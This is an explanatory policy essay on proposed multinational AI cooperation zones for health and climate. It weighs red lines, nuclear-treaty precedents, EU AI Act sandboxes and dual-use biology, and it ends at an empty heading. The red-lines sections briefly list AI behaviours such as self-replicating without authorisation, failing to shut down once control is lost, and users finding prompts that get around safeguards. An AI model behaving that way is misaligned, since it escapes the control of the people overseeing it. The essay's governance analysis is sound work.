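# International cooperation zones for AI in health, climate and sustainable development

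## What an international cooperation zone for AI would be

In an international cooperation zone for artificial intelligence (AI), several countries would jointly develop AI for agreed public purposes, such as health, climate and energy, and would agree to forbid certain other uses. The zone could be a site, a network or a legal status. The argument for combining joint development with prohibitions is that a government that gives up some uses of AI gains access to others, and partners who share data and machines gain some assurance about how the other partners will use them.

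No international cooperation zone for AI exists today, and no known treaty text or charter would establish one, whether under that name or as a "green zone" or "safe zone". The idea is still a proposal, and its parts exist separately in plans for joint laboratories, draft treaties, campaigns for prohibitions and a few working institutions. Anyone describing a whole zone has to infer much of it from these parts.

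### Models, compute and red lines

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. In a training run, a computer works through many examples, compares the model's answers with the right ones and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Compute is the computing power this takes, and engineers often count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A specialised model does one kind of task, such as reading X-rays, while a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, can do many.

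Suppose five countries want a model that screens for tuberculosis. It would score chest X-rays, and clinics would send everyone above a certain score for a laboratory test. Two of the countries have many patients and large archives of X-rays. A third owns a data centre, a fourth has a university group that knows medical imaging, and the smallest has hardly any radiologists and mainly wants to use the model.

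Suppose the hospitals supply a million images, training passes through them fifty times, and each image takes about 25 billion operations per pass. The total is 10⁶ × 50 × 2.5 × 10¹⁰, or 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One modern AI chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about three and a half hours. The largest general-purpose models have taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, at least eight million times as much. Compute is therefore this project's smallest obstacle. The hard parts, which a FLOP count doesn't measure, are obtaining the X-rays, protecting the patients' privacy and testing the model in real clinics.

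A red line is an agreed prohibition on a use of AI or on a behaviour of an AI system. Handing nuclear launch authority to a machine is an example of such a use from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in 2025. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists behaviours, including unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, distinguishes harms that better design or oversight can reduce, which call for ordinary safety rules, from harms that are inherent in a system's purpose and that no safeguard can sufficiently address, which call for red lines. By that test, a system for the mass surveillance of a population crosses a red line however accurate it is, while a tuberculosis model that misses too many cases needs more work.

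### A campus, a network or a certificate

In its most literal form, the zone would be a campus with a data centre, on land that one country provides. The members would sign a host agreement, a treaty between an international organisation and its host state that sets the organisation's immunities and duties. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual comparison.

For AI, the closest published design is the *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most mental work.) MAGIC would be a single secure facility and the only organisation allowed to train models above a set amount of compute, and all other advanced AI development would stop immediately. A zone for health and climate could also have a secure perimeter and multinational staff, but it would admit useful, comparatively harmless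 work and exclude the dangerous work that MAGIC is designed to contain. The zone's inspectors would therefore mostly look for forbidden projects presented as harmless ones.

On such a campus, the tuberculosis project would be easy to monitor. The two countries with the archives would remove the names from their X-rays and send copies, researchers from all five countries would work on the same machines, and the model would stay on the campus until the members agreed to release it. But health ministries would have to let patient data go abroad, and the host would gain leverage over the other members because it issues the visas and supplies the electricity. Building a new campus would also be excessive for a training run that takes an afternoon.

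In a network, the laboratories stay where they are but must follow common rules on security, record-keeping and the kinds of project they may take on. Federated learning could then let the X-rays stay in the hospitals. A coordinator sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own images and returns only the changed parameters. The coordinator averages the changes into a new shared model and sends it out for another round. Engineers already use this method, but that a zone would use it is an inference.

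Some published plans are closer to a network than to a single campus. Participants at a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, so that every country would have a basic level of compute, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). China's action plan of July 2026 includes cross-border data spaces in selected sectors, according to the Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026). Neither plan, as reported, makes access conditional on giving up any use of AI, and a shared facility without that condition is not a zone. A network is also harder to inspect and secure than a campus, because five laboratories need five sets of inspections and a lapse at the most careless one weakens security for all.

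A zone could also have no location. Governments would instead give a project a legal status that applies wherever it operates. That status might let the tuberculosis team bring chips through customs, obtain visas for its scientists and share medical data on a recognised legal basis in all five countries. These privileges are an inference, as no published text grants them as a package. The nearest text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty. Its Article VIII restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more powerful AI chips. Work on specific applications that does not advance general cognitive capabilities is "permitted and encouraged", and the examples include drug discovery, climate modelling and diagnostics, which would cover the tuberculosis model.

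A zone would go beyond permission and encouragement by adding the joint project and the privileges. A certificate is also useful only to the extent that the work matches the application. Suppose the team drops its small image model halfway through and starts improving a general-purpose model that can also read X-rays. The project keeps its title and purpose, but the team is now doing the kind of technical work that Article VIII restricts.

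The forms can be combined. For the tuberculosis project, a network whose members share a common legal status looks cheapest, because the patients' images and the scientists can stay where they are. A campus makes more sense when the work needs one very large machine, or when the partners trust each other so little that they want everything in one place.

### Near relatives

An international cooperation zone for AI would rest on an agreement among several governments, so a member that changed its mind would have to negotiate with the others. It could be confused with a special economic zone, where a single government relaxes its own taxes, tariffs or licences to attract business and can later withdraw those privileges. Chinese AI policy uses "zone" in a similar national sense. Xinhua Silk Road, for instance, reports on an initiative that asks high-tech zones to help write national and international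 standards and encourages open AI platforms.

A regulatory sandbox, such as those the European Union's AI Act provides for, lets a company test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The company brings its own data, money and plan, and keeps the product afterwards. Our five countries might well test their finished model in a sandbox before clinics use it, but a sandbox would not have helped them pool the X-rays or agree on who owns the result.

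Aid is closer in spirit. In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund. According to a United Nations document on the fund, it would give countries the minimum capacity to understand what AI can do for sustainable development, to adapt and build models for local needs, and to join international collaborations. An aid programme has donors and recipients, whereas in a zone the two countries with the archives would contribute something the others cannot easily buy, and all five would accept the same prohibitions. The fund could still help a zone, for example by paying the smallest member's share.

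A zone would also differ from an international regulator, which checks what others do, because it would do its own research and need checking itself. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recounts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three founders of OpenAI have called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The difference is smaller for the International AI Agency proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). That agency would promote research, access and benefit sharing (rules that give countries a part in the products, knowledge or income of joint work). It would also develop safeguards, which are the declarations, measurements and inspections that show whether permitted work is being diverted to prohibited ends. Such an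 agency could run a zone or inspect one, but doing both would be awkward.

Brookings argues that this kind of consolidation is premature and prefers the current decentralised efforts. The objection is weaker against a zone that covers a few named fields than against a world regulator. It becomes stronger if the zone's prohibitions also bind those outside it, because someone would then have to enforce them there.

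### How the idea formed

The oldest part of the idea is the phrase "AI for good". The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, launched a conference series under that name in 2017. Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and Ham (2026), in *Unlocking AI's Potential to Serve Humanity*, report that the series now has 53 UN partners. Their examples of such AI include a use of AI and satellite data in Uganda to trigger early action when drought threatens crops, and drones that carry aid in emergencies elsewhere. The series brings people together and runs competitions. It has made a long list of good uses familiar, which helps anyone drafting the purposes of a zone, but a conference doesn't have to decide which uses to exclude, as a zone would.

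There was a burst of calls for joint laboratories in 2023, when many people expected governments to create one large institution for AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) compared several possible institutions. One was a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would spread access to advanced AI. Another was an AI Safety Project, which would gather leading experts and large amounts of compute for research on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. The paper likened the safety project to CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, though the project would not have to be an intergovernmental body as they are.

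A zone may help poor countries less than other kinds of development spending would, because these countries face large obstacles to benefiting from access to AI. The paper's assessment of the Collaborative raises the same doubt. In the tuberculosis case, the smallest country may lack X-ray machines, or drugs for the patients the model finds, in which case a zone that delivered only the model would do little there.

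The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy institute, judged that by March 2024 the search for a single institution had faded. The technology was too varied and the politics too complicated, and many people now expected overlapping institutions for specific uses. Cooperation in individual fields fits that expectation. *Moving beyond competition* (2024), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, drew on 714 international policy documents to identify five fields where countries could gain from working together without much risk to their security: agriculture, education, cybersecurity, the environment and healthcare. Cybersecurity is an odd inclusion because it is clearly dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve beneficial and harmful ends. A tool that finds weaknesses in software can help people repair or exploit them.

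Red lines entered the discussion at about the same time. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of scientists, issued its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which encouraged domestic regulation and international collaboration to enforce red lines. The 2025 campaign asked governments for an agreement by the end of 2026. Xinhua reported that Guterres urged states at the Barbados summit to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. That timeline puts any such framework well past the campaign's date.

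The language closest to that of a cooperation zone comes from outside AI. *Finding Safe Harbors for Development Impact*, a 2023 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues for "safe harbors" in which Americans and Chinese could keep working together on health, climate and food while their governments compete. It cites a working example, the Global Health Drug Discovery Institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which the Gates Foundation and the city government launched and funded together. It also warns that health research once counted as a safe harbor, until the dispute over the origins of Covid-19 destroyed much of the trust. The work's benevolent purpose did not protect it when political relations worsened, which is a reason to give a zone written rules and a legal status rather than rely on goodwill.

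No institution yet combines these elements. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* divides the subject into seven building blocks, and a zone would need at least four of them: red lines, technical cooperation, benefit sharing and compliance mechanisms. Experts, states and international organisations have recommended dozens of institutional designs, but almost none have been created, according to the institute, with the possible exception of a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI governance. Twenty-nine countries have since agreed to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. It would cover AI innovation, development and governance in general, a much wider scope than a protected space for a few public purposes.

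### What a design has to settle

The tuberculosis project is about as harmless as AI work gets, but it still raises every question a zone would have to answer. The first is which uses to allow. Screening patients is fine, but the same archive could train a model used to turn away sick visa applicants at a border, and the two training runs would look nearly identical from outside. The second is who decides. Requiring all five governments to agree would let each one veto the others' medical research, while majority voting could allow a country's X-rays to be used in a project it voted against.

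Deciding who pays is hard because the members' contributions have no common price. A million labelled X-rays may be worth more to the project than the data centre, but only the data centre has a stated price. Choosing who checks the work is also difficult. Inspectors from a partner country understand it but may have other motives for inspecting, and anyone who can examine the training data thoroughly can see medical images. It is also unclear who benefits if the model works well and a company in the richest of the five countries wants to sell it to hospitals abroad. The patients whose X-rays trained it live in the two countries with the archives, and nothing in an ordinary research contract guarantees that their clinics will get the model free, or at all.

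## How the zones would relate to prohibitions on AI

A government might sign prohibitions on AI to get into a cooperation zone, use the zone for work that the prohibitions ban elsewhere, or join the zone first and sign the prohibitions later. The choice among these arrangements depends partly on what the prohibitions cover, and it determines what happens when someone cheats.

### Uses and behaviours

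A red line on a use forbids people to use an AI system for a particular purpose, whatever the system is able to do. A red line on a behaviour requires developers to build the system so that it never does a particular thing, even when a user asks. An essay on the OECD's AI website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, gives an example of each for mass surveillance. Under the use rule, nobody may deploy a system to follow people through public spaces, even if it is technically able to do so. Under the behaviour rule, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) must not track the neighbours' movements, even if its owner asks it to for security.

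The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also sorts its examples into uses and behaviours. The uses include weapons that kill without meaningful human control, social scoring, and chatbots that pass for human. The behaviours include self-replicating without human authorisation and failing to shut down once people have lost control of the system. The campaign also lists the "uncontrolled release" of hacking agents as a behaviour, although releasing software is something a company does.

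Forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours need different enforcement. An authority can usually punish a forbidden use only after someone has attempted it, whereas developers have to rule out a forbidden behaviour before release. The OECD essay proposes that developers prove in advance that their systems will stay within set limits, as nuclear plant operators must, but acknowledges that developers of today's language models probably can't. Developers don't understand the models' internal workings well enough, and users keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards. Some behaviours are also hard to define. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, but "power-seeking" could describe a system that requests more compute to finish a harmless job.

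*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of nineteen countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier AI developer. Prohibitions in these jurisdictions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities can enforce them only after harm occurs. The paper also maps provisions on three other subjects, and only 22 per cent of all the provisions, including the prohibitions, are in binding law.

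A behaviour rule would achieve very little for the tuberculosis project, because nothing in an X-ray reveals whether a nurse or a border official sent it. Only a rule that binds the five governments, and everyone they pass the model to, can keep the model out of the visa office. A behaviour rule would be more useful for a general-purpose model that the partners trained to read medical literature, because that model might also help someone modify a pathogen. A zone that stuck to specialised models could therefore rely mainly on use rules, but someone would have to enforce them for years after the models had left the zone.

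### What governments have agreed

More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations support the Global Call, which was launched at the UN General Assembly. Its organisers want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign endorses no particular list and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its organisers also described more modest outcomes for 2026: a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers to launch them. An eventual treaty would need a list of prohibitions, a way to audit compliance and an independent body to oversee it. National regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations.

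The organisers report some convergence among experts and diplomats, with six workshops in five countries each arriving at the same six subjects: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Governments had also made some relevant commitments before the campaign started. In 2021 all 193 UNESCO members adopted a non-binding recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

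By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement that the campaign wanted, but they had produced several weaker measures. On 9 November six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies signed the Paris Call. Under the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signatories will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) and publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms. But CeSIA, the French group that helps to run the Global Call, says the text is too weak. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

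Those two governments have dealt with each other separately. In September they made a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same month, the White House science adviser told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to the US government, President Trump and President Xi agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work.

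The clearest test of a binding prohibition came in Geneva on 21 November, at a conference on autonomous weapons. Seven countries had proposed negotiating rules for machines that can kill without human control, but the conference worked by consensus, so any state could block the proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that the delegates settled for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument of uncertain legal status. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they gave themselves until 2028 to do so. Three days later, Guterres repeated to the Security Council his call for a binding instrument, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

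There is currently no agreed international list of AI prohibitions that a new zone could adopt, so its members would have to write their own. At first, these would bind only the members.

### Reward, exemption or first step

No published plan compares the three possible relations, so the arguments for them have to come from neighbouring proposals.

Access to a zone could be a reward for accepting prohibitions on AI. Some governments would then accept prohibitions they would otherwise have declined, provided that joint development gives them something they couldn't get as cheaply alone, that members can withhold it from governments that refuse, and that it is worth more than the uses a government gives up. This is plausible for the smallest partner in the tuberculosis project, which has no plans for autonomous weapons. It is much less plausible for the United States or China, which would give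 up the most and need the zone the least.

Withholding the reward is also awkward when the reward is medical. Members would have to deny a screening tool to sick people because those people's government had refused to sign a rule about weapons. Once anyone published the model's parameters, members couldn't deny access at all. They could more easily withhold computing time, posts for scientists and a say in the next project.

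A state that broke the rules would lose its membership, but this may cost it less than it seems. Let B be the value of the remaining years of membership, k the share of that value that the state keeps after expulsion, and p the chance that inspectors catch it. If expulsion is the only penalty, the state gains by cheating whenever the forbidden use is worth more to it than p(1 − k)B. Suppose a member expects 50 million dollars a year for ten more years, so that B is 500 million, ignoring interest. If the state keeps 60 per cent of that value through copied models and trained staff, expulsion costs it 200 million. With an even chance of detection, the expected loss is 100 million, a fifth of B.

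If a zone is an exemption from a prohibition, the prohibition has to exist first. The argument for an exemption is that a prohibition simple enough to check, such as a cap on the compute in any training run, will also block useful work. People could do some of that work safely under joint supervision, the argument goes, and inspectors can watch one shared site more closely than every laboratory in the world. On this view, governments should forbid the work everywhere else and allow it in the zone. MAGIC, the single secure facility proposed in 2023, follows this logic for the most advanced models. The Chemical Weapons Convention already works this way on a small scale. A member state may make the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, but may hold no more than one tonne of them in total.

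This reasoning fits precautionary limits better than red lines. The Global Call defines red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", which rules out exemptions for zones. Mass surveillance, for example, would still be unacceptable if five countries ran it together. An exemption from a compute cap is easier to justify, since large training runs are dangerous only because of what they might produce, which supervision can change. A health zone would seldom need that exemption anyway, because a training run like the tuberculosis project's is far below any cap seriously proposed for frontier models.

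A violation would have more serious consequences than if the zone were a reward. A state that did the work outside the zone would break the prohibition itself and face any penalties it carried. If the state misused the zone's work, the other governments might withdraw the exemption from the whole site, and innocent members would lose their projects too.

The case for a first step starts from the failure in Geneva and rests on four assumptions: that governments refuse prohibitions mainly because they can't be sure others will comply, that joint work would give them the contacts and methods to become surer, that trust built in medicine would extend to weapons and frontier models, and that there is time to wait. All four are open to doubt. The ABC News account suggests that Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing such weapons, and more trust wouldn't remove that motive.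 The quarrel over the origins of Covid-19 also damaged shared health research between America and China.

Under this arrangement, a member that built a prohibited system at home would not have broken any rule, because it would not yet have accepted the prohibitions. Its partners could complain or leave. They could guard against indefinite delay by setting a date in the founding agreement after which any state that had not signed the prohibitions would lose its membership. No published plan includes such a clause.

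### The nuclear exchange

Governments have tried trading access to a technology for a promise not to misuse it. On 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency, which would allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. The speech, known as Atoms for Peace, led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957, but the agency did not become the large store of material he had described. Instead, supplier governments made their own deals, in which a country received a reactor, fuel and training in return for a promise to use them peacefully.

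The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, added a general prohibition. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them "or other nuclear explosive devices". Article III obliges these states to accept IAEA safeguards, and forbids all parties to supply them with nuclear material or specialised equipment unless safeguards apply to it. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy for states that keep their other promises. It also commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

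The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is close to the model of a zone as a reward. But because Article IV describes peaceful nuclear energy as a right, governments have long argued about how far suppliers may restrict it. A zone's founders would face the same argument if they declared AI for health to be a right and then tried to use it as an inducement. The treaty also lets a state leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

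The older deals could fail, as they did in India. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later called CIRUS, at Trombay, near Bombay, and the United States supplied the heavy water. India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement provided for no inspections. CIRUS started up in 1960, and Indian engineers extracted plutonium from its spent fuel. India used that plutonium in a device it exploded in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974.

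The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied having broken its promise, although Canada had warned in 1971 that it would not accept this interpretation. Other governments had also taken the idea of peaceful nuclear explosions seriously: the United States and the Soviet Union had both tried using them for excavation, and Article V of the treaty promised other states a share in the benefits. India had never joined the treaty, so the test did not violate Article II, but it exposed a weakness in the 1956 promise. "Peaceful purposes" describes an intention, which the reactor's owner can interpret, while Article II prohibits a kind of object regardless of what its owner intends to do with it. A zone that admitted any work "for health" would have the same weakness as the 1956 promise.

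The penalties came too late to undo much. Canada suspended its nuclear assistance within days and ended it permanently in 1976, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. But India kept the reactor, the plutonium plant and the engineers, and ran CIRUS until 2010, so k in the earlier calculation was close to one. In 2008 the suppliers' group reopened civilian nuclear trade with India, which still had not joined the treaty. States that had signed the treaty to get such trade could reasonably wonder what they had gained by signing.

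Taking back shared technology after a violation would be harder with AI in one respect, because a member can copy a model's parameters far more easily than it can build a second reactor. Computing time is more like reactor fuel, since the recipient needs a continuing supply. If members ran models on the zone's own machines, the zone could still cut off their access.

### The Frontier AI Collaborative

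The closest AI equivalent of the nuclear exchange is the Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies proposed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* in 2023. It could buy access to existing models or pay for new ones, then offer them at prices poorer countries could afford. The paper compares it to Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for low-income countries, and to the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel.

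The Collaborative could also offer membership, and with it access to its safe technology, as an incentive for countries to join an agreement to regulate AI more strictly or restrict military AI. The paper calls this "more speculative" than spreading the technology. It adds that a technically strong, neutral group of countries might ease a race between the great powers, because a state that could rely on the group would have less to lose by falling behind.

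The Collaborative would distribute the most useful general-purpose models, which may also be the easiest to misuse. The paper's remedies include excluding states that are likely to want AI for non-peaceful ends and requiring states to accept the rules before they join. The first remedy would weaken membership as an incentive to accept the prohibitions. Membership can change the behaviour only of governments that would otherwise refuse them, and a cautious Collaborative would exclude those governments while rewarding states that would have complied anyway.

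A zone for health and climate could avoid some of this. A specialised model for reading X-rays gives little military help, so the partners could admit governments that they would never trust with a frontier model. But the zone would also offer a smaller inducement, because a government that wants powerful general-purpose AI won't give up much for a tuberculosis model.

The same paper also mentions penalties for staying out. States might refuse to import AI from countries without an international certificate, just as they close their airspace to flights from countries that don't meet aviation standards. A zone could combine the two, but import bans would need the cooperation of large markets, and five countries with a medical project don't control those markets.

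### The distraction objection

Some campaigners for red lines consider a "CERN for AI" a distraction, and much of their case would apply to a cooperation zone. They argue that AI may cause a catastrophe within a few years or even months, and that the world lacks political will and enforcement, not research. They also ask what the new laboratory would do. The Simon Institute counts fourteen prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label, with quite different aims.

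One version of a CERN for AI would merge the leading companies into a single project while everyone else stopped. That might make the world safer, but it is out of reach, because the companies show no interest in merging and few of the idea's supporters openly ask for everyone else to stop. A second version, popular with Europeans who want technological independence, is a new public laboratory. It would start two or three generations behind the leading companies and add one more developer to the race. A third would concentrate on safety research, and nobody would have to act on its findings. Governments might fund either of the last two, but neither would do much about the danger.

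The campaigners also worry that the zones could draw attention away from prohibitions. Building something together is more attractive than banning something, and ministers who have announced a laboratory may feel that they have dealt with AI. The campaigners want governments to agree on red lines now, then create an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. Technical thresholds could follow, as they did after the European Union passed its AI Act. The campaigners also cite the ozone treaties as a precedent. Governments signed a general convention in Vienna in 1985, agreed on specific limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and tightened them later.

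The argument is convincing against anyone who presents a health zone as protection from dangerous frontier models, since a tuberculosis project deserves money for finding tuberculosis. The historical part of the argument is weaker. Eisenhower offered nuclear cooperation in 1953, the inspectorate followed in 1957 and the general prohibition came only in 1970, which is nearly the reverse of the order the campaigners recommend. The Vienna convention was also mostly an agreement to cooperate on research and monitoring. But because nuclear cooperation came first, India got a reactor fourteen years before the 1970 treaty came into force. Cooperation can therefore come first, but the Indian case shows the danger of handing over the sensitive parts before the rules exist.

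One reply to the objection is that prohibitions alone offer little to states without AI industries. Schwab and colleagues observe that for many of the governments they studied, getting a fair share of AI's benefits is the more pressing issue. The same concern arose on 25 November 2026, when a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in both creating and regulating AI. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate properly in the next UN dialogue.

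The Montreal Protocol supports this reply better than it supports the objection. China and India stayed out in 1987 and joined only after the parties had agreed, in 1990, on a fund to help developing countries replace the banned chemicals. The protocol also restricted trade with outsiders, so their decision to join can't be credited to the fund alone. And the fund covered the direct cost of obeying the prohibition, whereas a health zone would offer benefits unrelated to that cost.

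The campaigners can answer that countries without AI industries aren't the ones that need restraining, and that these countries lose almost nothing by giving up uses they never planned. That is largely true today, but such a country would still have to pass laws and admit inspectors, and if it stayed out it could host a company escaping stricter rules. A modest inducement might be enough to persuade it to join, but would not bring in the United States or China.

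Another reply is that verification needs experts, and joint work would train them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* lists safety specialists among the scarce resources that a Collaborative could pool. In the tuberculosis project, staff from five countries would learn to keep records of training runs, check that a partner had used the data it declared, and test models built by others. An inspectorate would need those skills, but it would also need people who can find dangerous behaviour in a general-purpose model, and a project on reading X-rays would be poor preparation for that. Training can also be misused: Canada trained Indian engineers as well as supplying the reactor.

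A shortage of experts is only part of the problem. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied have the power to act on their findings, and that no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Most of the people a zone trained would therefore go home to institutions that could report a dangerous model but could not stop its release.

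## Deciding which work may take place inside a zone

A zone's founders would need a rule that someone other than the applicant could apply. India's promise of "peaceful purposes" is not firm enough, and no published plan for a zone contains such a rule. However, laws, draft treaties and company programmes already use four tests that a zone could borrow. An admissions office could judge work by its stated purpose, its field, what the model could do, or who will use it.

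### Stated purpose

Under a purpose test, applicants submit a proposal describing their aim, data and expected results, and a panel of experts judges it, much as a grant committee would. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives scientists free use of those models on roughly this basis through its AI for Science programme. It judges proposals on scientific merit, potential impact and technical feasibility, and screens out research that could enable harmful applications in biology. The rules leave the final choice to Anthropic "in its sole discretion". A zone would need a less one-sided process, probably with a panel from several countries and a right of appeal.

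Applicants can lie about their work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated groups know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Honest projects can also change direction, as when a tuberculosis team drops its image model and starts improving a general-purpose one. A contract can address some of these changes. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* terms, an approved organisation may do only the research it described in its application, and must report any material change to what it submitted.

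A purpose test also turns away people who have nothing to hide. A group studying how an unfamiliar family of proteins folds may not know what the work is good for until it has finished, and it will invent a medical purpose if the panel insists on one.

### Field of application

A test based on a project's subject is easier to run. Applicants show that their project belongs to a subject on an agreed list, and an official can check this without understanding much of the science.

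The best legal example is Article 59 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies inside regulatory sandboxes. A hospital that took X-rays to treat patients can't simply hand them to a software developer, because EU law restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes. Article 59 lets a developer in a sandbox reuse such data to build, train and test an AI system that serves a substantial public interest in one of five areas:

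- public safety and public health, including the detection, diagnosis and treatment of disease
- the environment, including measures to limit climate change or adapt to it
- energy sustainability
- the safety and resilience of transport, critical infrastructure and networks
- the efficiency and quality of public administration and public services

Belonging to one of these areas is the first of ten conditions. The developer must need the personal data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems because anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. It must keep the data in an isolated environment that only authorised people can access, watch for serious risks to the people concerned, and be ready to stop processing the data. Personal data that the project creates may not leave the sandbox. The developer must keep logs and a full account of the training and testing, and delete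 the personal data when its participation or the retention period ends. The authorities publish a short summary of the project.

Under Article 59, work in the sandbox also may not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data it uses. The developer therefore couldn't use the sandbox to stop any patient in the tuberculosis archive from crossing a border. The rest of the Act, not Article 59, governs how the finished model is later used on other travellers.

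All this helps only where a sandbox exists. The Act originally gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to set up at least one, alone or jointly. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to move the deadline to 2 August 2027. Spain started early with a pilot. But in a country that uses all the extra time, a hospital will have nowhere to apply for another eight months. Of the Act's options, a joint sandbox is closest to a cooperation zone, since several governments could run it under a common admission rule.

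Article 5 of the same Act, by contrast, bans selling or using AI for certain practices in any field. These include social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, predicting from a person's profile alone whether they will commit a crime, and scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances, such as searching for a missing person. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and entering a sandbox doesn't suspend them. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

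The exceptions still depend on purpose. Article 5 forbids employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so the same camera and software could be illegal for measuring employees' enthusiasm but legal in therapy. Neither article would keep weapons out of a zone, because the Act does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. A zone's founders would themselves have to exclude weapons, as CERN's did.

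A test based on a project's field mainly errs by admitting too much. Refusing visas to people with tuberculosis, for example, could pass as public health because it is a form of disease control. The test can also be too narrow. A better way to compress images would help every radiologist but belongs to no area on the list. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) regulates how people use the company's products instead of sorting customers by field, and it does not categorically exclude any industry.

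### Dual use in drug and protein design

A list of approved fields gives the least protection in biology, because someone who knows how to change what a body does in order to treat it often also knows how to harm it. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

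AI doesn't remove the ambiguity between beneficial and harmful research. A drug-design model may predict how strongly a candidate molecule will act on its target and whether it is likely to be toxic. Chemists use the toxicity prediction to reject candidates, but someone trying to cause harm could use it to select them. In protein design, a scientist picks a target molecule and the software proposes small proteins that bind tightly to it, to activate it, block it or deliver something to it. Whether the result is a treatment depends on the target and on what happens in the body after the protein binds. The computation can be the same for beneficial and harmful work, so an inspector who sees only the computation may not be able to tell them apart.

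To turn a biological design into a weapon, someone still has to make the substance, keep it stable and get it into people, and much of biology has no plausible harmful use. Epoch AI, a research institute, has catalogued 1,196 AI models in biology. A zone's admissions office needs a way to identify the few that could help someone make a weapon, because rejecting every model would shut out a large part of modern medicine and admitting every model as "health" work would let the dangerous ones in.

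### Capability

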